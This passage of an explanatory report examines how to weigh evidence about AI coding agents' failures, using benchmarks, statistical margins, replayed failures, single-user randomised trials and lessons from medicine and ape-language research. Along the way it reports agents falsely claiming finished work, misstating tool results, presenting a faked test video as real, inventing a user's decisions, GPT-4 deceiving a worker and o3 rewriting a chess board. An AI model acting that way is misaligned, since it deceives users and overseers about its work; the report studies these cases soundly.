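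These comparisons also have confounds. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which Anthropic thinks may be one reason the longest turns became shorter. New users could shift any average from those weeks even if the agent did not change. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates in a typical category varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next, although the largest differences were between models. The tiny rise in false claims of completion from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is therefore not evidence that behaviour got worse, but the threefold rise in misstated tool results is harder to dismiss. Normal variation also partly explains why Anthropic was slow to recognise the faults behind the complaints of spring 2026.

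Even with large amounts of usage data, a company often can't tell whether a model's work was correct. Before Schwartz found the wrong formula in his physics paper, a judge reading the session would have seen a professional-looking draft and little sign of an error. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on its own employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, but it relied on Claude to decide which sessions had succeeded. Judges may also see only part of the work. In the API study, Claude could read the conversation up to each tool call but not what followed, and OpenAI's judge labelled only the last reply.

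The company also has an interest in the result, and it chooses what to measure, how strictly to define it and whether to publish. Williams and colleagues mainly wanted to predict a model's misbehaviour before release, by having it answer real conversations from an earlier model's users. As a precaution against bias, they publicly registered their predictions and statistical tests before looking at the results for GPT-5.4. They reported that the predictions were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, and that one of them was 21 times too low. They also corrected an error that had favoured their own method. Readers have more reason to trust a company that publishes results like these, but they still can't repeat the analysis without the conversations.

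Outsiders can use public data to estimate roughly how often models misbehave in real use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real ChatGPT use. The public data predicted the real rates to within a factor of about three on average. WildChat is least useful for the failures that power users of coding agents complain about most, because the errors for the six categories most relevant to agents, including false claims of completed work, were about 37 times larger than for the others.

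Anthropic has also let outside researchers choose what to measure in its usage data. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford, each of which studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic's system analysed the conversations inside the company and released only aggregate findings, so the researchers could not read a conversation to check whether Claude had labelled it correctly.

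## Benchmarks, replayed failures and randomised trials

The outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot had to rely on the company's records and on Claude's labels. Anyone with access to a model can avoid relying on either by giving it the same tasks repeatedly and checking the results themselves. Because the tasks stay the same, a change in the score can't come from a change in the mix of tasks, which might explain some of the change in Vanik's logs.

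### Daily benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way each time. MarginLab, which has no ties to the companies that build the models, runs one every day to check whether Claude Code has got worse. qwesr123 writes in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* that Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 prompted the project.

MarginLab gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent changes the code of a software project and automated tests check the result. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends SWE-Bench Pro over the older SWE-bench Verified, which had become contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its tasks in training.

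The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests every model in the same set-up so that it can compare them fairly. MarginLab runs the newest release of Claude Code with the newest model, as a customer would. Its score depends on the model, the harness and the servers, so a drop could come from a change in any of them.

In late January 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 points over the previous month. This led to a long discussion on Hacker News, where one reader objected that the daily scores were meaningless because a score had to move by 14 points in a day to count as significant.

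The reader was right about the daily scores. If an agent passes a share p of its tasks and each of n runs is independent, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For an agent that passes about half of its tasks, this gives a margin of 13.9 points either way for one day (50 runs) and 2.5 points for a 30-day month (1,500 runs). The margin for a difference between two months is about 3.6 points, because both scores have error. The 4-point drop, which amounts to two more failed tasks a day, was therefore probably real, but only just large enough to detect.

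The runs are not fully independent. Suppose the same 50 tasks come up every day, and the agent always passes 20 of them, always fails 20 and has an even chance of passing the other 10. The daily margin would then be only about 6 points. But an overloaded server could spoil many runs on the same day, which would widen the margin.

A co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended in the discussion that MarginLab use 300 tasks and run them 5 or 10 times a day. Even 5 times would produce 1,500 results, making each daily score as precise as the tracker's monthly one. Running the tasks several times a day could also show whether scores fall at busy hours, which one run a day cannot.

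Daily scores also produce false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, an unchanged agent has about a 79% chance of at least one "significant" day in a 30-day month (1 − 0.95³⁰). A user who checks the tracker whenever the agent seems stupid will eventually find a bad score that appears to confirm that impression.

### The tracker during the Claude Code dispute

On 6 April 2026, as Vanik's analysis was spreading, StanAngeloff, whose own experience matched the complaints, noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker "is reporting Nominal". Two of the faults that Anthropic later acknowledged, the lower default effort and the caching bug, were active that day.

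The tracker could have missed these problems for several innocent reasons. The caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and a benchmark run is unlikely to sit idle that long. Anthropic's own tests had found medium effort only slightly less intelligent, and a loss of one or two points is smaller than even the monthly margin of error. Anthropic later found that its instruction to write less caused a 3% drop, which would also have been too small to detect in a single day's score. One commenter suspected that Anthropic could recognise the benchmark and give it full reasoning, but offered no evidence.

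The "Nominal" rating is therefore good evidence against a collapse on short, self-contained tasks, but weak evidence about Vanik's complaint, which was about long, unsupervised work on a compiler.

Another tracker found a large difference between models. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports a median score of about 54% in the two weeks after the release of Opus 4.6 and about 65% in the two weeks after Opus 4.7. OpenAI's Codex stayed between 54% and 58% through three model versions. Brown sells access to many competing models and uses the results to argue against relying on one provider.

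Brown also says that a later drop in Claude Code's score, to about 52%, was too large to be noise. If Brown's daily sample was 50 tasks, like MarginLab's, the margin around 65% would be about 13 points, so a single score of 52% would be borderline, though a full week at that level would be convincing evidence of a real drop.

### One person's ledger of failures

Benchmarks use other people's tasks, but a power user can turn failures from their own work into tests. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) did this in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, using a private repository of notes and scripts for job applications, language study and administrative deadlines. Three AI agent tools edited the repository daily under one set of rules. From 4 September to 15 October 2026, he required a record of every repeatable failure, its fix and the reason for the fix.

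Hassanzadeh Aliabadi compiled a ledger of 118 failures from these records. The largest category, with 48 entries, was stale documentation, meaning statements that had been correct until something else in the repository changed. Another 20 were wrong facts stated by an agent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 extracted the entries, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing the original labels. Their category labels matched 72.6% of the time, and he resolved the disagreements himself.

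He found 35 of the 48 cases of stale documentation on 14 October, when he ran two audits of the whole repository. Stale documentation makes up 41% of all failures with that day included and 16% (13 of 83) without it. The count rose that day because he looked harder, but a reader who saw only the weekly counts could easily think the repository had suddenly become much worse.

The ledger is more useful than most for studying whether failures return, because it records what happened after each fix. The same kind of failure came back in 39 cases, and in 8 it did not come back for at least seven days. The outcomes of the other 71 were unknown, mostly because he had made the fix less than a week before the study ended. Like Meiklejohn's database, the ledger has no count of tasks that went well, and it omits small mistakes that he corrected in conversation.

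Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also measured how much an LLM audit misses. He took a snapshot of the repository from before he corrected 47 known stale statements, and added 20 errors. Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of the planted errors on average, but only 50% of the real ones. All nine audit runs, on three models, missed the same 12 real errors. The true detection rate could be even lower, because an earlier LLM audit had found 22 of the 47 known errors. A user who tests a failure-finding tool only on planted examples may therefore think it works much better than it does.

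### Replaying failures with and without their fixes

Each time an agent failed, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi could add a written rule or an automatic check to prevent a repeat. The total length of the rules tripled in six weeks. McMillan's experiment with rules files found no detectable effect of length, so length alone may do little harm, but outdated rules can still interfere with new work. To find out which fixes still mattered, he replayed five past failures.

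For each, he made two copies of the repository, one as it was just before the fix and the other identical except for the fix. He gave Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times in each copy, for 30 runs in all. The experiment took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in tokens.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old totals in the documentation after adding an instruction file | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
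| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a long dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a reset command | Script that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a job will take | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

The agent declined all six runs of the last task because another of the user's rules required agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The copies contained old deadlines, but the agent read the current date from the computer's clock. The same rule stopped one run of the first task.

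In three of the four tasks that the agent completed, the failure occurred neither with the fix nor without it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests that newer models may no longer make some of these mistakes, but only the task about the reversed decision properly tests this. In the cover-letter task, both copies contained a written ban on long dashes, so the experiment removed only the check that enforced it. In the reset task, no run tried the dangerous command, so the script had nothing to block.

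The original failures also involved Claude Opus models and Antigravity, another agent tool, while these replays used Sonnet. A failure might not recur in a replay because the model had improved, because Sonnet behaves differently from Opus, or because the reconstructed prompt lacked a detail that triggered it.

Three clean runs are also too few to show that a failure has gone. If a failure happens in a fraction f of runs, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that three runs are all clean is therefore 12.5% for a failure that happens in half of runs and 51% for one that happens in a fifth. At 95% confidence, three clean runs rule out only failure rates above 63%. A user needs 59 clean runs to rule out rates above 5%, and 299 to rule out rates above 1%.

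The same arithmetic explains why useless rules can seem to work. Suppose a failure happens in 10% of runs. After one failure, the user adds a rule that has no effect, and the next three runs go well. Without the rule, there was still a 73% chance that all three would go well.

The result for the old totals is more persuasive, but the numbers alone are not conclusive. Three of the five finished runs failed. If the check made no difference, those three failures could fall among the five runs in ten equally likely ways, only one of which puts all three in the copy without the check. The probability of that split is 0.10, so even the most extreme result could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

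The records of those runs show how the check prevented the failure. When the check was active, it blocked the agent's first attempt to save the work and listed the lines that were wrong, and the agent then corrected them. These records are better evidence than the five outcomes alone.

Replays on older models gave one more hint that automatic checks can work where written rules do not. Sonnet 5 once drafted a letter with a long dash, and the check rejected it. Sonnet 4.5 greatly overestimated the length of a job in two of three runs without the relevant written rule and two of three with it.

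### How developers misjudged their own speed

A failure can be replayed only if someone can recognise and recreate it. Many field reports are instead general judgements, such as that a tool has made the user faster or that an update has made the tool worse. Becker, Rush and colleagues compared such judgements with a measured effect in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

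METR researchers recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers first listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the tasks were listed before the toss, developers could not improve their results with AI by choosing smaller tasks.

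The measure was:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without it) − 1

The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

These experts were judging their own work and still got the direction of the effect wrong. They could not see the same task done both ways, so each estimate depended on an imagined alternative. A power user who thinks a new model is worse than the old one has the same difficulty, because they usually see only one model attempt each task. Meiklejohn's report that the festival cards did not respond to clicks required no such comparison, because he could check it by clicking on them.

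The 19% figure is out of date. The developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. They also worked on large, mature projects with strict standards. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero change (38% less to 9% more, and 15% less to 9% more).

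METR considers these estimates unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants did not submit tasks they were unwilling to risk doing without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates.

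*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tried to estimate how much larger the speedup from AI would have been if the experiment had included the missing tasks and developers. In the data that METR released, AI sped up work by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour. For the developer who seemed to benefit most, the estimate was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as the best cases in the data. This raised the overall estimate to 20%, but the data cannot show how much AI would have helped on tasks that nobody submitted.

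### A randomised trial with one user

A power user can run a randomised trial alone, using a design from medicine called the n-of-one trial. In medicine, a single patient switches between two treatments several times in a random order, ideally without the patient or the doctor knowing which one is in use. The design suits long-lasting, stable conditions and treatments whose effects start and stop quickly. Doctors often leave a gap between periods so that one treatment can wear off before the other begins.

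Some users already collect enough data for such a trial. In *Claude Code EAP Report*, Christie (2026) compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on 2,837 of his own tasks. An LLM judge rated 12.0% of Opus 4.5's tasks and 5.4% of Opus 4.6's as failed. Opus 4.6 also spent longer exploring before editing anything.

In the Claude Code dispute, one possible explanation for the fall in Vanik's reads per edit was that Opus 4.6 reads less. It did not seem to read less for Christie, but his data end on 16 February, just as Vanik's ratio fell most sharply.

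But Christie did not assign the tasks at random. He used Opus 4.5 over 70 days and Opus 4.6 over 13 mostly later days. The newer model got a larger share of harder tasks, Claude Code was changing, and Christie may have become better at using it. He lists all these problems and concludes that changes in his own work could explain every difference he found.

Random assignment would have dealt with most of them, because each would have affected both models about equally. For a user who wants to know whether high reasoning effort leads to fewer false reports of success than medium effort, the trial could work as follows:

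1. Choose one outcome before starting. For example, a task counts as a failure if the agent reports that it is complete but the work does not pass a check that the user wrote beforehand.
2. Write down the tasks in advance and put them into pairs of similar size and type. For each pair, toss a coin to decide which task gets high effort.
3. Start every task in a new session with the same rules file, the same harness version and no saved memory. This does the job of the gap between treatments. Tasks that build on one another's code should stay out of the trial, or work from the same starting copy.
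4. Have a script choose the setting and hide it from the user. Score the work before revealing which setting produced it.
5. Count every assigned task under its original setting, even if the user gives up on it.
6. Decide on the number of tasks in advance and do not stop early because the result looks good.

The user needs a single outcome because testing many increases the risk of false findings. Christie ran 529 tests, and about 26 would have been significant at the 5% level by chance even if the models had been identical. He therefore used a much stricter threshold, which 141 tests passed, but a stricter threshold does not remove confounds.

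Hiding the setting matters because users' expectations affect what they notice. In the January discussion on Hacker News, someone who runs a consumer AI product recalled announcing improvements that had not been released, and users immediately wrote in to praise them. A user in a trial may still guess the setting from the agent's speed, so they should record a guess for each task. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and only the automatic checks are unaffected by their expectations.

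The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, each setting needs roughly:

tasks = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. To detect a fall from 50% to 25%, the user needs about 55 tasks for each setting. A fall from 20% to 10% requires about 200, and a fall from 10% to 5% about 430. These are large numbers for most people, but not for someone like Christie, who got through 2,837 tasks in about ten weeks.

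Suppose 40 of 200 tasks fail at medium effort and 20 of 200 at high effort. The difference is 10 percentage points, plus or minus about 7. That would be good evidence that high effort reduced failures on this user's tasks in this harness, but much weaker evidence about other users, whose habits and projects differ.

A user comparing two settings should also be less likely to hold back tasks than the participants in METR's comparison of AI with no AI, since the user has an agent either way. A strong preference for one setting could still lead them to hold some back, so the task list has to come first. The trial also works only for versions that are still available, so Vanik could not have used one in April to learn how Claude Code had behaved in January.

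### What tests miss

Most benchmarks contain only tasks that a program can score, which excludes much of the work that Greenblatt complained about. Even in ordinary coding, work that passes the tests may not be good enough to use. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them, and they would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. They could reject a change because its main function failed, it broke other code or it was badly written, and an automated score may miss any of these problems.

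In a long project, an agent has to build on its own earlier work, whereas in a benchmark it usually starts with code that people wrote. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests this by having agents extend the same program repeatedly, and measures how the structure and wordiness of the code change as well as whether the program runs. Quality problems accumulated over the repeated tasks. A tracker that starts every task afresh would not detect that kind of decline.

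Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. A good score on honesty is less reassuring if the model could tell that someone was checking.

Logs of ordinary work have an advantage here because the user wants the job done and nothing about the task is staged. A replay keeps some of that realism, but small discrepancies can change the result. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's copies, the agent declined the task in 7 of the 30 runs because the old deadlines did not match the computer's clock.

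## How much weight one user's report deserves

Most readers of a field report will decide whether to believe it without replaying the failure or running a trial. Researchers disagree about how much this sort of evidence is worth. Sceptics cite a field of science that anecdotes led astray, while defenders note that in medicine, a description of one patient is often the first sign that a drug is dangerous.

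### Anecdotes about talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to express something new. Francine Patterson reported similar inventions by Koko, a gorilla who learned more than 1,000 signs.

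Researchers studying ape language wrote down the most impressive combinations of signs but did not work out how often an ape would produce one by chance. Herbert Terrace, a Columbia psychologist who had hoped to prove that apes could use language, decided to document every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. The videos showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim repeatedly demanded an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

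Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the evidence for scheming. In one famous example, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind. People who retell this story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not browse. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what else the researcher contributed. A power user's log at least includes the user's prompts.

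The paper recommends publishing anecdotes with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a description of the conditions. For instance, it accepts that OpenAI's o3 cheated at chess, because o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a powerful chess program. But it criticises the study that reported this for also counting some unexpected moves as hacking, since they could have been bad moves.

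One objection is that a single case matters when people are worried about the worst a model might do. Summerfield and colleagues reply with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One wrong call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of wrong calls can show which. This argument is good for judging motives and rates, but weaker for judging whether something can happen at all. When Codex gave Luu a video from a faked browser environment, that one case showed that Codex could present a fabricated test as real. Its developers would want to know that even if they could not explain it.

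Too much caution has also misled people who study animals. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how earlier researchers refused to explain animal behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions, and later ones were surprised to find complex cognition in apes, crows and octopuses. Dismissing every anecdote avoids false alarms but means missing some real discoveries.

Terrace's evidence also came largely from one chimpanzee, but it was better than the "water bird" story because he had recorded the dull and failed attempts too. A power user who saves and counts every session does something similar, but also needs to check their own prompts for cues, as Terrace checked for cues from the trainers.

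### Medicine's defence of the single case

In *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (2001), the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke argues that reports on individual patients have high sensitivity, meaning they pick up a large share of real new effects. Their specificity may be lower, meaning they also raise more false alarms. A randomised trial is the best final test of a treatment, but someone has to notice an unexpected effect before anyone can design a trial to measure it. According to Vandenbroucke, case reports prompted most or all of a series of drug withdrawals in the years before the article.

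He also calls their record "amazingly good", because a review found that 35 of 47 anecdotal reports of side effects were clearly correct. That review is Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, which looked back after 18 years at first reports from four medical journals in 1963. The breakdown is less flattering to anecdotes:

| Type of report | Reports | Judged correct |
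|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases, such as an immediate collapse or damage where the drug was applied | 14 | 14 |
| Cases with convincing evidence, such as a reaction that returned when the patient took the drug again | 14 | 14 |
| Cases that needed verification | 19 | 7 |

Venning accepted the first 28 reports because of the evidence they contained. Only the other 19 depended on later verification, and 7 of them (37%) passed. The review is therefore much stronger evidence for trusting well-documented anecdotes than for trusting anecdotes in general.

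Some of the 12 unverified reactions may still have been real. A few were common problems, such as hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill, that only a large study could link to a drug. The 19 doubtful reports also included heart attacks caused by the pill. Researchers took seven years to verify that link, and it took 13 years to be generally accepted.

Most reports of suspected drug reactions are never thoroughly tested. *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke, Price and colleagues, 2006) followed up 63 suspected reactions from 1997 and found that 52 had received no detailed evaluation. Controlled studies supported only three. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) looked at 56 suspected reactions that researchers had found by searching databases of reports, and found no study that confirmed any of them. An untested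 report may be true, but the lack of a refutation is not evidence for it. Field reports about AI may be even less likely to be tested, because providers can withdraw a model first.

Some anecdotes need no confirmation. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) gives the example of a kidney stone made almost entirely of a drug, which shows that the drug caused the stone. A stone with only a trace of the drug is weaker evidence, because it might have formed anyway. Even a definitive case does not show how many patients are at risk.

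A log can contain equally direct evidence. Anyone who reads the log of the Transluce session with the 16 blank answers can see that the agent invented the user's decisions, but not how much the model, the harness or the instructions contributed.

Anecdotes work best for effects that are large or unusual. Vandenbroucke describes a "rule of four" from research on poisoning at work: people tend to discover a hazard spontaneously if it at least quadruples the risk of a disease and one doctor or agency sees at least four cases within a short time. Venning likewise accepted a report of five patients who developed a kidney disorder after taking degraded tetracycline, because both the disorder and the use of degraded tetracycline were unusual. The Thai words that Anthropic's corruption bug put into English answers were similarly unusual. But false reports of success are already common, so one user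 would have trouble noticing a 20% increase.

### Likelihood ratios for published reports

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, while a ratio of 10 raises a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) to 53% (odds of 10 to 9).

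Suppose a million people use a coding agent that has not changed, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a run of failures so striking that they publish it. About ten such reports will appear through bad luck alone, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. If the agent has become worse, and each user's chance of such a run is 1 in 100, at least one report is practically certain. The likelihood ratio for "someone published a striking report" is therefore about 1.00005, so a reader who thought there was a 10% chance of a decline should still think so.

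If the reader had instead picked one user in advance, and that user had the same run of failures, the ratio would be 0.01 ÷ 0.00001, or 1,000, which would raise a 10% chance to more than 99%. Even if the two logs were identical, this one would be much stronger evidence, because the reader would have seen it whatever it contained.

Vanik's logs became famous because they seemed to show a decline, so they have the weakness of any report selected after its results were known. His later logs would not have this weakness if he had committed in April 2026, as any power user can, to publishing the same measurements for the next three months whatever they showed.

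The number of reports can be informative even when the existence of one is not. In the example, a real decline would produce about 10,000 reports instead of ten, so ten reports would be strong evidence against a decline that large and widespread. In practice, readers seldom know how many users would publish a bad run.

Selection is much less of a problem when a report claims only that a behaviour has happened at least once. If an agent never fakes test results, a million users searching for a genuine example will find none. The only remaining doubt is whether someone forged or misread the log.

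For other claims, better documentation can raise the ratio a great deal. Suppose a user claims that a particular update made an agent worse at their tasks. With invented but plausible figures, the evidence might add up like this:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of the evidence below | | 10% |
| Someone else checks the log and confirms the failures | 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 | 25% |
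| The user dated the decline to within a day of the update before learning about the update | 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 | 84% |
| In a replay, the task fails in 8 of 10 runs with the update and 2 of 10 without it | About 47 | 99.6% |

The 0.05 for the date is based on a 60-day log, in which three days fall within a day of the update. If the provider made ten changes, spread over those 60 days, a randomly chosen date would fall within a day of one of them about half the time. The ratio would then fall from 16 to 1.6. It would also fall if the reader heard about this user only because the dates matched.

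The ratio for the replay compares failure rates of 80% and 20% with a rate of 50% for both versions. It is slightly too high because those rates were chosen to fit the result.

Detail that nobody checks adds much less, because a mistaken user can publish exact percentages as easily as a correct one, especially if a model writes the analysis, as Claude did for Vanik. The ratios can be multiplied only if each piece of evidence adds something new, and a second chart from the same log usually adds little.

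### What 2,000 sessions are worth

Sessions from the same project tend to have similar results because they share code, rules and a type of task. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sessions in each project, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between projects. ρ is 0 if the project makes no difference and 1 if every session in a project has the same result. Dividing the total number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative.

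Suppose a power user has 2,000 sessions in four projects of 500 each, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26, so the log gives about as much information as 77 independent sessions. If 20% of the sessions failed, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for 2,000 independent sessions. The usual correction for having only four projects widens it to about 14 points.

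More sessions from the same projects would hardly help. Even with 5,000 sessions in each project, the log would provide only about as much information as 80 independent sessions. If the original 2,000 sessions had come from 40 projects of 50 sessions each, they would provide about as much as 580.

The true value of ρ could easily be higher than 0.05. Tang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.18 between consecutive sessions in the same repository. If that correlation came entirely from lasting differences between repositories, the 2,000 sessions would provide only as much information as about 22 independent sessions.

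These figures apply to one person's failure rate across similar projects. The log is a sample of only one user, so it can't be used to calculate a margin of error for a claim about all users.

### When nothing has gone wrong

Satisfied users often answer a field report by saying that they have never seen the problem. Like a few clean replays, a clean log rules out only failure rates above a certain limit. Setting the chance of n clean runs, (1 − f)ⁿ, equal to 5% gives a shortcut for that limit, called the rule of three:

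highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ n

A user who sees no failures in 300 independent sessions can only rule out failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. They therefore can't refute someone who says that the failure happens once in 200 sessions.

Clustering weakens this evidence too. 2,000 clean sessions would rule out failure rates above 0.15% if they were independent, but only rates above about 4% if they are worth just 77 independent sessions. Both limits also depend on the user noticing every failure.

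### Why an average may not describe anyone

An average over a million people can hide high failure rates for some users, and it can also show a pattern that is wrong for every one of them. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) illustrates this with typing. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, because they are more experienced. But when any one person speeds up, they make more mistakes, so someone who relied on the pattern across people would wrongly advise a typist to type faster to reduce mistakes.

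Fisher and colleagues looked for differences between group and individual results in six studies that had measured the same people many times. In one, 78 people answered questions about their mood four times a day for 30 days. Across people, the average correlation between fear and avoiding activities was 0.46. Within individuals over time, it averaged 0.23 and varied widely. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that a few people had a negative correlation, so they seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

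The study's best-known finding is that variation was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each group figure summarised dozens of people, and such summaries vary less than one person's results. The differences between the group and individual average correlations are more convincing, although the two averages roughly agreed in four of the nine comparisons.

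Adolf and Fried reply in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that group results can still apply to individuals if researchers account for the ways people differ. Random assignment is one way to do this, but it gives the average effect across people, so one person's result may still differ.

The same problem can arise with usage data. Suppose that two people each have 1,000 sessions with a coding agent, and that the one with harder tasks uses high reasoning effort more often:

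| | Failures at high effort | Failures at medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| User with hard tasks | 270 of 900 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| User with easy tasks | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Both together | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

High effort is better for both users, but looks more than twice as bad as low effort in the combined data. Each user would choose the better setting from their own log and the worse one from the combined average. A power user's log can therefore deserve a lot of weight in decisions about that user's own work, even if it deserves little in an estimate for the public. The user still has to check that they gave both settings similar tasks.

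### Testing a cause as doctors do

Doctors who suspect a drug reaction ask when it started, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, whether it returned when they took it again, and what else could have caused it. The Naranjo scale assigns points to the answers to such questions. In one case scored in *Polymyalgia Rheumatica (PMR) and Polymyalgia Rheumatica-like (PMR-like) Manifestations in Cancer Patients*, a reaction got two points for starting after the drug, two because the doctors had excluded other causes, one because it improved after they stopped the drug and gave a treatment, and none for re-exposure because the patient never took the drug again.

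The caching bug of spring 2026 shows how a user could apply these tests. Suppose that in early April a Claude Code user notices the agent repeating work and forgetting why it made earlier edits. The user suspects that leaving a session idle for more than an hour causes the problem.

The problem should appear only after a long break. The user can check this in every session in the log, since one bad session after a break could be a coincidence. Anthropic released the faulty change on 26 March, so earlier sessions should be normal even after a long break.

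If the bug caused the problem, the problem should disappear in a new session. That would be weak evidence by itself, because a new session also removes the long conversation and the agent's earlier mistakes. Recovery after Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April would also be ambiguous, because the company had raised the default reasoning effort three days earlier. Recovery would be more convincing if the user had used high effort throughout.

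The user can try to bring the problem back. They could copy a session, leave both copies for 70 minutes, and have a script send one of them a trivial message halfway through so that it is never idle for an hour. If only the idle copy becomes forgetful, and this happens repeatedly, the idle time is very likely the cause. This test is in one way better than re-exposure in medicine, because a doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and a placebo at once.

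Aronson and Hauben note that re-exposure is more convincing if the patient does not know about it. Likewise, this test would be more convincing if the user judged the replies without knowing which copy was idle. A negative result would still not rule out the suspected cause, because another experiment at Anthropic was suppressing the bug in most command-line sessions.

People may write vaguer instructions after a break because they have forgotten the details themselves. Sending the same next message to both copies controls for this rival cause. It also controls for conversation length, task difficulty and the effort setting, which are almost identical in the two copies.

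A known mechanism also makes a drug reaction more credible, particularly if it would cause another effect that doctors can check for. Similarly, Anthropic believes the caching bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because the servers had to reprocess text they would normally have kept in a cache. Lower reasoning effort would tend to use less of the allowance. A user who found both forgetfulness and unusually high usage in sessions with long breaks would therefore have had good reason to suspect a caching fault rather than the lower default effort.

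These tests could not have identified the faulty code, but they could have identified the condition that triggered it.
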